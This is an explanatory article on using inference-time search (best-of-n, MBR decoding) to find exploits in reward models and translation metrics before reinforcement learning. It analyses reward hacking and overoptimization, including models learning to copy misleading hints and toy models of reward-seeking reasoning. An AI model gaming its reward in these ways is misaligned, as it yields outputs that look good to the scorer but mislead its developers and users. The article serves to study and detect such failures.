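# Inference-time search as a test of reward models before reinforcement learning

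## What the test is and why it is cheap

Reinforcement learning is a standard late stage of training a language model. The model generates outputs, a scoring system scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the score, so developers use a second model to assign it. That second model makes mistakes. If it scores some kind of bad output too highly, training can make the language model produce that output often instead of occasionally.

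Developers can use inference-time search to look for such mistakes before reinforcement learning. "Inference" means running a model with its weights fixed. A developer draws many outputs from the starting model (the model before reinforcement learning), keeps those that score highest, and reads them. If these outputs are bad, that points to a flaw in the score, but whether training would exploit the same flaw is an empirical question.

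### Reward models and judges

A reward model is trained to take a prompt and an output and return a score, which then serves as the target of training. Developers usually build one from comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check recent sources. The second answer is the preferred one, and the pair becomes one training example.

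The standard way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice, so reducing the loss raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them, and a reward of 3.1 means nothing by itself. The network is normally a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced by one that outputs a single number.

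In machine translation, scoring models are called metrics. Two that recur in this literature, COMET and BLEURT, learn from human ratings of translation quality and compare a translation with a reference, a translation known to be good. A quality estimation (QE) model scores a translation using only the source text, with no reference. When developers use any of these as a training target, it serves as a reward model and has the same weaknesses.

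A judge is a general language model prompted to grade outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints a well-known judging prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the judge to compare two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, then give a short explanation, then a verdict in a fixed format. It also instructs the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, which suggests its writers expected these to cause errors.

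In mathematics and programming, a program may compute the score by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running a set of tests. This removes the noise of human preference, but the score can still miss part of the task. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a specification contains many requirements and a test suite checks only some of them.

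### How training uses the score

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the optimizer adjusts the weights. This loop repeats, often for thousands of batches. Each update depends on the advantage, which is an answer's score minus the score expected for that prompt. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

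The two algorithms that matter most here estimate the expected score differently. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict it. PPO also clips its updates. Once an answer's probability has moved a set fraction in the desired direction, PPO stops pushing it further until the next round of samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of answers to one prompt and uses their mean score instead of an additional network's prediction. It subtracts this mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers to a mathematics problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

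Many training runs also subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's. The penalty keeps the outputs similar to the starting model's, which the reward model is more likely to score correctly. Lambert observes that developers often turn the penalty off when they train on problems with checkable answers. With or without it, the training loop includes no separate check of whether a high-scoring answer is good.

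### Proxy, gold and exploit

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score being optimized, from the gold reward, which is the more trusted score or human rating that the proxy stands in for. They connect the two through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls; *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way.

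The definition describes a trend, so it can miss some scoring errors. Wahi points out that an error may do harm from the first step, or may raise the proxy while real quality stays flat. A word for the flaw itself is therefore useful. An exploit is a kind of bad output that the reward model scores highly, such as a padded answer or a fluent translation of a different sentence.

Not every error in a score can be exploited. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. Errors matter when they change the ranking, especially near the top, because search and training both end up at the highest-scoring outputs. A reward model can have decent average accuracy on a fixed set of pairs and still rank the top outputs badly.

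The test needs a referee to judge whether a winner is bad. This can be human raters, a rule-based check, or an independent metric. The referee's independence is important because a referee that shares the reward model's flaws will miss the same bad outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that developers commonly evaluate a reward model with the same signal that trained it, human approval, so failures in training and evaluation tend to coincide.

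### Three ways to search

Best-of-n is the simplest inference-time search method. It draws n outputs for a prompt, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n makes the pool more likely to contain an excellent answer. As Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) remark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, it also makes the pool more likely to contain an output that exploits the reward model. This second effect is what makes best-of-n useful for testing the reward model.

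In machine translation, best-of-n is called reranking with a QE model. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) first generates candidate translations and then ranks them, in the simplest version by a single QE score for each candidate. The candidates can be random samples or come from beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial translations at each step.

A metric that needs a reference cannot rank candidates so directly, because for a new sentence there is no reference. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets around this by letting the model's own samples serve as references. Let x be the source sentence, C the set of candidates, S the set of samples used as references, and u(x, h, s) the metric's score for candidate h when s is the reference. MBR decoding keeps the candidate with the highest average:

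winner = the h in C that maximizes (1/|S|) · Σ u(x, h, s), summed over all s in S

Here |S| is the number of references. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Eikema and Aziz, 2021) intuitively describes the winner as the translation closest to all the other probable ones, as measured by the metric.

A small invented case shows how this can expose a metric. The German sentence is "Der alte Mann verkaufte sein Haus", and the model has produced three translations:

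- A: "The old man sold his house"
- B: "The elderly man sold his house"
- C: "The man sold his house"

C is the bad one because it leaves out the man's age. Each of the three serves as both a candidate and a reference, so each is also compared with itself. The sums below omit these self-comparisons, assuming that a perfect match always earns the same score and so adds the same amount to every total. They also assume that a pair gets the same score whichever member is the reference.

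A sensible metric treats "old" and "elderly" as near equivalents and scores A and B at 0.9. The omission lowers the score to 0.6 for A and C and 0.5 for B and C. A metric that penalizes omissions less and word choice more could instead give 0.8 for A and B, and 0.9 for either of them with C.

| Candidate | Average under the sensible metric | Average under the lenient metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75 | (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85 |
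| B | (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70 | (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85 |
| C | (0.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.55 | (0.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.90 |

A wins under the sensible metric and C wins under the lenient one. A person who reads the lenient metric's winners across a few hundred sentences will start to notice missing adjectives. The advantage over a test set built around known errors is that nobody has to suspect omissions in advance. A complication specific to MBR decoding is that the metric receives raw samples instead of the proper references it was designed for, so a strange winner may be due to the set-up and not the metric. That needs a separate check.

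### Search first, then train

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) state the proposal most directly in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They argue that before anyone optimizes towards a neural metric, it is necessary to know which bad translations it scores highly, and that MBR decoding is a way to find out. Their procedure follows the general form of the test. They drew 100 samples per sentence from a translation model and used them as both candidates and references. They compared the winners under COMET with the winners under an older metric that compares strings of characters and words, looking for recurring errors. Then they wrote a rule-based check to count those errors over the whole test set. The next step in the test is to fix the reward by adding training examples that penalize the exploit, revising the judge's prompt, or adding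 a test to the checker. The search is then run again before training begins.

Research papers already routinely apply the same idea to chat models, usually with another model as the judge. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a typical "Best-of-N test". Several proxy reward models choose the best of n responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with n ranging from 1 to 405, and one gold reward model scores the chosen responses.

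The alternative is to train a model on the reward and evaluate the result. Frick and colleagues call this the ultimate test of a reward model, but also "prohibitively expensive". PPO usually involves four large models: the one being trained, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the network that predicts expected scores. The result is also hard to interpret. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* notes that it depends on the algorithm, the architecture, the compute and other settings, so a poor result does not by itself show that the reward model is bad.

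Search avoids most of this because it updates no weights. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also stresses this feature of best-of-n. Reusing samples saves even more. Each reward needs its own training run, but samples from the starting model don't depend on the reward, so the same pool can test many reward models. Frick and colleagues stored 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts, 81,760 in total from four language models, and every reward model they compared could score the same pool. The correctness labels, which came from the underlying benchmarks, could be reused too. One pool also covers every smaller search. Gao and colleagues used a single set of samples to compute results for every n up to their maximum. After repairing a reward model, a developer can rescore the old pool and see immediately whether the exploit still scores highest. MBR decoding takes more compute,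 since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, but Amrhein and Sennrich consider that acceptable for an analysis that nobody has to run regularly.

The test saves compute, but it is useful only if it predicts what training will do. It may not, because search finds only outputs that the starting model already produces with some frequency, while training can make very rare outputs common. Evidence has to come from cases where researchers have both searched against a reward and trained on it, or on something close to it. For each case, we need to know what search found, what training did, and, most easily overlooked, whether the failures were of the same kind. For example, gold scores might fall in both settings, but search might turn up padded answers while training produces invented citations. A developer who had changed the reward to discourage padding would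 have been right to expect a failure in training, but would not have fixed the problem that caused the invented citations.

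## How far sampling reaches compared with training

Elementary probability shows that search can easily miss a rare exploit that training would make common, and that it can also pick out flukes in the scoring that training would never learn.

### What n samples can reveal

Suppose the starting model produces an exploit with probability p each time it answers a prompt. One draw misses the exploit with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

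P(at least one exploit among n outputs) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An exploit with p = 1% appears in 15% of pools of 16 outputs, 63% of pools of 100, and 95% of pools of 300. When np is well below 1, the probability that a pool of n outputs contains the exploit is close to np.

A developer who has checked S outputs and found no exploit can estimate an upper bound on the exploit's rate. If the exploit occurs at rate p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^S. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/S, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding none in 60,000 outputs therefore puts the upper bound at about 1 in 20,000, with 95% confidence. A training run that samples a million outputs would still produce an exploit of that rate about 50 times, even if training did nothing to make it more common.

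The bound also assumes independent samples, and outputs that share a prompt are not independent. Suppose an exploit works on only 1 prompt in 200 and appears in 10% of the outputs there, for an overall rate of 0.05%. A search with 600 samples on each of 100 random prompts has a 61% chance of including no affected prompt. The developer would then report a rate below 0.005%, a tenth of the true rate. With one sample on each of 60,000 different prompts, the expected number of hits is 30.

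If the evaluator reads only the highest-scoring output from each pool, finding no exploits is weak evidence that the lower-scoring outputs contained none.

### What best-of-n does to the distribution

Best-of-n can select an exploit only if at least one of the n draws contains it. The probability of selecting an exploit is therefore at most the probability of detecting it, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that a single draw contains it. Since this never exceeds np, best-of-n can make an output at most n times as common as it is in single draws.

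Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability. Let F be the share of the starting model's outputs that score no higher than output y, and F⁻ the share that score strictly lower. If no two outputs tie:

P(best-of-n returns y) = F^n − (F⁻)^n

An output with the top score has F = 1 and F⁻ = 1 − p, which gives the detection formula again. Lower-ranked outputs are less likely to win, and a larger n can reduce their chances. For example, an exploit that makes up 1% of outputs and ranks just below the best 5% has F = 0.95 and F⁻ = 0.94. It wins on 6.9% of prompts at n = 16 but on only 0.4% at n = 100, which is below its 1% share of outputs. A developer who looks only at the largest n can therefore miss a flaw that a smaller n would have shown.

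To compute the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model, replace each output's score with its percentile u among the starting model's outputs, from 0 to 1. The starting model's percentiles are spread evenly, with density 1. The winner's percentile has density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of these densities, taken over the winners. That is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. Hence:

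KL(best-of-n from starting model) ≈ log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 128 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

At large n, every additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

Researchers comparing best-of-n with PPO plot gold reward against KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, they calculate this divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula they treated as exact for years. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n returns the better one every time, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model almost never produces the same output twice. If no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most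 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a billion and n at 1,000, that is 0.002 nats. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, but one-letter answers or translations of very short sentences may not.

### Where the training objective points

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The distribution that maximizes this objective has a known form, where r(y) is the score of output y:

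optimal probability of y ∝ (starting probability of y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of one in a million and scores 2 points above every other output, and all the others score the same. With β = 0.1, the exploit's exponential factor is exp(20), or about 485 million, times that of the other outputs. Multiplying by the starting probability gives the exploit a weight of about 485, against 1 for all other outputs combined, so the optimum puts about 99.8% of its probability on the exploit. Best-of-1,000 sampling against the same reward model would select the exploit on only about 0.1% of prompts, so a developer who read the winners for 200 prompts would probably see nothing wrong.

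The penalty fails to stop this because it grows only with the logarithm of the change. Moving nearly all the probability to a one-in-a-million output costs 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1 that is a penalty of 1.4 points, for a gain of 2. The result depends sharply on β:

| β | Optimum's probability of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.8% |
| 0.15 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.0055% |

Training puts more than half the probability on the exploit once its reward advantage exceeds β·log(1/p), where p is the exploit's probability in the starting model. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer in that model, this threshold would rise by only 6.9β, or 0.69 points at β = 0.1, but a search would need a thousand times as many samples to find it.

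### Training still has to find the exploit

A real training run may never reach the optimum. PPO and GRPO learn from outputs that the model has sampled, so the detection formula also applies to training. A run with 1,000 steps of 1,024 outputs each draws about a million samples. If the exploit's rate is one in a million and nothing else in training changes it, the run has a 64% chance of sampling the exploit at least once, and one sample contributes to only one update.

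Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact account of how a trait grows once training has begun to reinforce it. They show that training obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that one can observe in the output:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

A training step changes the average trait score by Cov(ω, s), where s is an output's trait score, ω is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before, and the covariance is taken over the model's outputs before the step. For a yes-or-no trait with rate p, the change is p(w − 1), where w is the average ω among outputs with the trait. Doubling an exploit's rate therefore adds only one in a million if the rate was one in a million, but ten percentage points if it was 10%. As a result, a rare exploit can grow for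 much of a run before anyone notices.

The equation also shows a difference between training and search. If training doubled an exploit's odds at regular intervals, an exploit that started at one in a million would reach even odds after about 20 doublings, compared with about 10 for one that started at one in a thousand. But the starting rate has to be above zero. Soubki and colleagues used GRPO to train a toy policy on 512 prompts, each with 16 possible answers. Traits the reward never measured still spread if they correlated with it, but a trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread.

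Training can make an exploit common even if it is absent from every early sample, provided that parts of the exploit also raise the score. For example, an answer might fool the reward model most when it combines a confident tone, an invented citation and a long closing summary. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of the starting model's outputs, all three occur together in one output in a million. But if each feature raises the score a little by itself, training can push each from 1% to 50%, and by then one output in eight has all three. A search over 1,000 outputs from the starting model will almost certainly miss the combination, but it will contain about ten examples of each feature, and these should be common among the highest-scoring outputs. If the features raise the score only when all three are present, training can find the combination only by chance.

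### Noise that search selects and errors that training learns

A bad output that scores highest among the samples does not always predict a failure in training. Some scoring errors are specific to one output, as when an odd phrase raises the score by a point but a slightly different phrase would have lowered it. Other errors recur across prompts, as when a reward model adds half a point to any answer with bullet points.

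Best-of-n selects for both quality and noise in the reward model's score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value and overpays. Similarly, the reward model is likely to have overrated the highest-scoring output. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and noise, which are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs will then score on average 4.6 of these standard deviations above the mean. Half of that lead will be noise, but the output's quality will still be 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

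A false alarm requires another condition, such as noisier scores for bad outputs. That is plausible when the reward model has seen few such outputs. Suppose 5% of a translation model's outputs are garbled, and their scores have the same average as those of sound translations but twice the standard deviation. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a garbled translation gets the top score in more than 90% of searches over 1,000 outputs. Someone reading the winners would conclude that the reward model prefers garbled text, even though half the garbled outputs score below average.

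Training responds mostly to how a type of output scores on average. If garbled text scores high only by chance, the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely roughly cancel over thousands of prompts, so the covariance between reinforcement and garbling in the Price equation is near zero. The cancellation can fail if training repeats the same few prompts so often that the model learns particular high-scoring outputs. Otherwise, comparing average scores helps distinguish noise from an error that training can learn. If flawed outputs score higher on average than the rest of the pool, and do so across many prompts, the reward model has a shared error that training can learn. If they stand out only among the top-scoring outputs, noise is a likelier explanation, though a rare type of flawed output that the reward model consistently favors could produce the same pattern.

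A model can learn an error shared across prompts even when every response is scored correctly. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint attributed to another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question. In a separate evaluation, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

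Best-of-n would not have exposed this problem. The reward was accurate, so any search that sampled a correct answer would have returned one, even on a question with a wrong hint. The model learned to copy hints because copying often earned a high reward on the training prompts. Checking the highest-scoring samples tests the reward model, but this failure came from training with an accurate reward on those prompts.

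The number of prompts on which a strategy works also seems to matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model of reward-seeking, which is reasoning aimed at the reward itself. Lowering the starting probability of such reasoning does not stop it from dominating if training is diverse enough. Both works are about traits in general and neither tests search, but they suggest that a mild flaw in the winning samples on many unrelated prompts should worry a developer more than a severe flaw on only one.

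### Why quality rises and then falls

The percentiles from the KL calculation also explain the shape of overoptimization under best-of-n. Let g(u) be the average gold reward of outputs at percentile u of the proxy reward. The winner's expected gold reward is the average of g(u) under the density n·u^(n−1). As n grows, this average depends increasingly on the outputs with the highest proxy rewards. If gold reward increases with proxy reward over most of the range but drops at the top, the winner's expected gold reward rises with n at first and then falls.

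Khalaf and colleagues state this as a theorem. For any bounded gold reward, the curve has at most one turning point, and the slope of g at the two ends determines its shape. The curve can improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It rises and then falls only if the gold reward increases at the bottom of the proxy scale and decreases at the top.

The theorem is too broad as stated, which two invented curves make clear. The first is g(u) = u − u^99, where quality rises until about the 95th percentile and then falls to zero. The second adds u^9999, which stands for a sliver of excellent outputs at the very top. Under best-of-n the average of u^k is n/(n + k), so the results are easy to compute:

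| n | Gold reward, first curve | Gold reward, second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The first curve rises and falls as the theorem predicts. The second has two turning points, although the theorem would classify it as steadily improving based on its end slopes. The conclusion holds when g has a single peak, and many reward models may be close to that. But a developer cannot assume this in advance, so a curve measured up to n = 1,000 does not establish what stronger optimization will do.

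Sampling can reach a reward model's errors, and errors among the highest-scoring responses matter even at quite small n. In a controlled experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and made the proxy disagree with the gold reward only among the highest-scoring responses. Even when the disagreement covered just the top 5%, a selection rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response beat best-of-n by 10% in gold reward from about n = 50. The detection formula gives a 92% chance that a pool of 50 contains at least one of those top responses.

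### Small average errors and heavy tails

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how much a small average error in the reward model can reduce the gold reward of the chosen outputs. The reduction depends on coverage, which is how well the starting model's samples represent a target model's outputs. Their coefficient C is the average, over the target's outputs, of the target's probability divided by the starting model's, so a high C means poor coverage. They prove that for any method of choosing outputs with an imperfect reward model, there are cases in which the gold reward of the chosen outputs falls short of the target's by at least ¼·√(C·ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's outputs.

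By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average proxy reward can exceed the average gold reward by at most √(C·ε²). If the reward model overrates the one-in-a-million exploit by 2 points and is otherwise perfect, ε² is 0.000004. That is a root-mean-square error of 0.002 points, too small for an ordinary accuracy test to detect. For a trained model that almost always gives the exploit, C is about a million, so √(C·ε²) is about 2 points. Best-of-n cannot raise any output's probability more than n-fold, so its C is at most n. At n = 1,000, the gap between proxy and gold reward is therefore at most about 0.06 points, even though the same reward model can mislead training by 2 points.

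Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can perform well at a suitable n but degrades once n passes a threshold, and they offer an alternative selection method that avoids the decline. Khalaf and colleagues propose ways to stop where performance peaks. Such methods make sense for someone who wants good answers from a flawed reward model, but they are counterproductive for testing one because they suppress the failures the developer is trying to find.

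The worst case for a KL penalty is a heavy-tailed reward error, where extreme overestimates are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that training with a KL penalty can still exploit the reward under such errors. In an invented example, the chance of an overestimate larger than R points is 1/R², so errors above 1,000 points occur once in a million outputs. Moving 1% of the model's probability onto those outputs raises the expected reward by at least 10 points and adds 0.08 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.008 points at a penalty weight of β = 0.1. Raising β does not help, because the model can always move a smaller share of probability to even more extreme outputs, gaining more reward for less KL divergence. Meanwhile, the gold reward can stay at its starting value.

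A pass/fail checker cannot have a heavy tail of errors because its scores are bounded, and clipping a reward model's scores also removes the tail. When scores are unbounded, search gives some warning of a heavy tail, because the largest error grows faster as samples are added. If errors are normally distributed, going from 100 to 1,000 samples raises the expected largest error from 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations. If the chance of an error above R points falls as 1/R², the same increase in samples raises the typical largest error from about 10 points to about 32.

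## Translation metrics: what MBR decoding revealed and what human raters confirmed

Machine translation is a convenient field for trying the test on real reward models, because every translation can be checked against its source text and a short program can count some errors, such as wrong years. Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR decoding to look for errors that COMET fails to penalize. Two years later, in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had human raters judge the translations that such a search selects.

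### Wrong years and misspelled names

Amrhein and Sennrich trained two small translation models, one from German to English and one for the reverse. From each model, they sampled 100 translations of every sentence in a news test set of about 1,000 sentences per direction. They sampled from the model's full distribution, including unlikely words, so the translations contained more mistakes than its normal output would.

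They chose winners with four metrics. BLEU and chrF++ are older metrics that count the word or character sequences a translation shares with its reference. The other two were the 2020 and 2021 versions of COMET. The first was trained to predict overall quality ratings, and the second to predict scores from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a procedure in which experts mark each error in a translation and how serious it is.

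One German sentence reports that a musician named Green left a band in 1970. MBR decoding with COMET chose the translation "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." With chrF++, it chose a translation with the correct year. In another example, the surname of the Algerian president Tebboune became "Tebboene". Most of the samples had the numbers and names right, so correct translations were available.

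To count such errors, a script compared the numbers in each winning translation with those in the source, and name-tagging software compared people's names with those in a human reference translation. Both results are F1 scores, which combine the share of the translation's numbers or names that are correct with the share of the expected ones that it contains. A perfect match scores 100.

| How the translation was chosen | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
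|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

The script also flagged some correct translations, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked the flagged numbers by hand. False alarms made up around 3% of all numbers, whichever metric chose the translation. Real errors made up 4.4% under BLEU, 4.6% under chrF++, 7.2% under the 2020 COMET and 16.6% under the 2021 COMET.

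The evidence on names is weaker. The check is noisy, since even a second human translation scores only 74 to 78. The 2020 COMET's problem with names is clear only in translation from English to German, because from German to English it did no worse than BLEU.

Beam search, the usual way of producing translations at the time, made the fewest errors in numbers of all the decoding methods, so anyone evaluating COMET only on ordinary translations would have had little chance to notice the flaw. MBR decoding exposed it by using COMET to choose from a pool of translations with more of these errors.

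### Separating blind spots from side effects of the search

MBR decoding can also select a translation with a wrong year because it uses samples as references. If those samples are full of other errors, one wrong digit may make little difference to the comparison.

Amrhein and Sennrich examined this with an MBR-based sensitivity analysis of the 2020 COMET. They scored a human translation against the same 100 samples as before, changed one detail in it, such as a digit, and scored it again. Because the samples stayed the same, the drop in the average score measures how heavily COMET penalizes that change. For comparison, they made the same kinds of change to randomly chosen nouns. They then repeated the analysis by altering the beam search output and scoring it against two human translations.

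| What they changed | Average loss with samples as references | Average loss with human references |
|---|---|---|
| A number | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| A name | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| A random noun | 0.232 | 0.360 |

With human references, COMET's score fell further for every type of error, so the poor references had masked part of each error's effect. But changing a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as changing a number. COMET itself was therefore less sensitive to changes in numbers than in nouns. BLEU showed the opposite pattern, with larger drops for numbers and names than for nouns.

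A translation with the wrong year, 1980, could beat one with the correct year, 1970, because wording that scored slightly higher was enough to offset the wrong digit. With samples as references, replacing one digit lowered a German–English translation's score by 0.024 on average, while replacing the whole translation with another human translation raised or lowered the score by about 0.11. A single wrong letter in an ordinary noun lowered the score by 0.27, about eleven times as much as a wrong digit.

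The sensitivity analysis did not cover the 2021 COMET, but another experiment suggests that much of its 16.6% came from the set-up. Amrhein and Sennrich selected the sample closest to the two human translations instead of the one closest to the other samples. The 2021 version's F1 score for numbers rose from 82.4 to 91.4 for German to English and from 77.1 to 86.0 for English to German, while the 2020 version's scores hardly changed. Both versions then did about as well as BLEU for German to English, but were still 3 to 8 points behind the two older metrics for English to German.

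This second experiment is often more relevant to a developer, because training on a reference-based metric can use the human translations in the training data as references. An error that scores well only against sampled references may then never earn a high reward. The 2021 COMET did pose a danger, but a developer who took the 16.6% at face value would have overestimated it.

### The corruption test that COMET had passed

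In 2021, the organizers of WMT, an annual machine translation conference, had already tested COMET on number errors. They took correct human translations, swapped the numbers in a copy of each, and compared COMET's scores for the two versions. COMET usually scored the correct one higher.

This is consistent with the search results. When two translations differ only in a number, any penalty above zero ranks them correctly, even one of 0.02. Candidates in a pool of samples differ in many ways, so the outcome depends on how large the penalty for a wrong number is compared with the effect of the other differences on the score. Reinforcement learning also compares sampled outputs that differ in many ways, so the search is closer to how the reward model will be used in training than a test on pairs that differ only in a number.

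Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to repair the metric by retraining the 2020 COMET on its original set of about 640,000 examples plus about 61,000 translations in which they had corrupted a number or a name. They gave each corrupted translation the human rating of its uncorrupted version minus a fixed penalty. With the largest penalty, the average loss for a changed number rose from 0.037 to 0.393, slightly more than the loss for a noun. The metric's agreement with human ratings of whole translation systems stayed about the same.

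According to the sensitivity analysis, the repair had largely worked. But when the search was repeated, the F1 score for numbers rose only from 90.3 to 92.7 for German-to-English translation and from 89.1 to 90.2 for English-to-German, still below BLEU in both directions. Adding more corrupted examples did not help.

The mismatch probably arose because the retraining data and the sensitivity analysis used the same kinds of artificial change, so the analysis tested the metric on what it had just been trained to detect. Amrhein and Sennrich also suspect that the language model inside COMET may represent different numbers almost identically, a problem that a little extra training would not fix. A developer who has patched a reward model should therefore repeat the search, because the model can pass a test built from the patch's own examples and still have the flaw.

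*Breeding Machine Translations* (Jon and Bojar, 2023) went beyond sampling by using a genetic algorithm, which alters and recombines candidate translations and keeps those that a metric scores highly. When the target was a single metric, such as COMET, the algorithm found bad translations with high scores without anyone specifying in advance what kind of error to look for. These examples showed that the reference-free version of COMET was much easier to fool than the reference-based one. The search can reach outputs the translation model would almost never sample, though some may be so unnatural that training would never reach them either.

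### Numbers and names in current metrics

Later versions of COMET handle numbers better than those of 2020 and 2021. *xCOMET* (2023), which introduced a version that also marks where the errors are, reports that the weakness appears to be fixed, based on a test with corrupted English translations from Chinese and Hebrew. The larger xCOMET model found at least one error in every Hebrew–English translation with a swapped number and in all but 2.9% of the Chinese–English ones. When names were swapped, it found none in about 7% of translations for both language pairs. Either kind of error lowered the typical score by about 20 points out of 100.

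A 20-point drop is much better evidence than the 2021 result, which showed only that the correct version usually scored higher. But xCOMET was trained partly on deliberately corrupted translations, so the same caution applies as with the retrained COMET.

Other tests are less encouraging. *ACES* (2023), which evaluates metrics on a large collection of known translation errors, found that they performed poorly overall on the group of errors that includes wrong numbers, dates, units and names. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on 1,031 pairs of translations that differed by a single error, such as "king" for "duke". They found blind spots in every metric, although Google's MetricX-24 did best overall. Classical Chinese is an unusually hard case because the metrics were trained mainly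 on modern languages.

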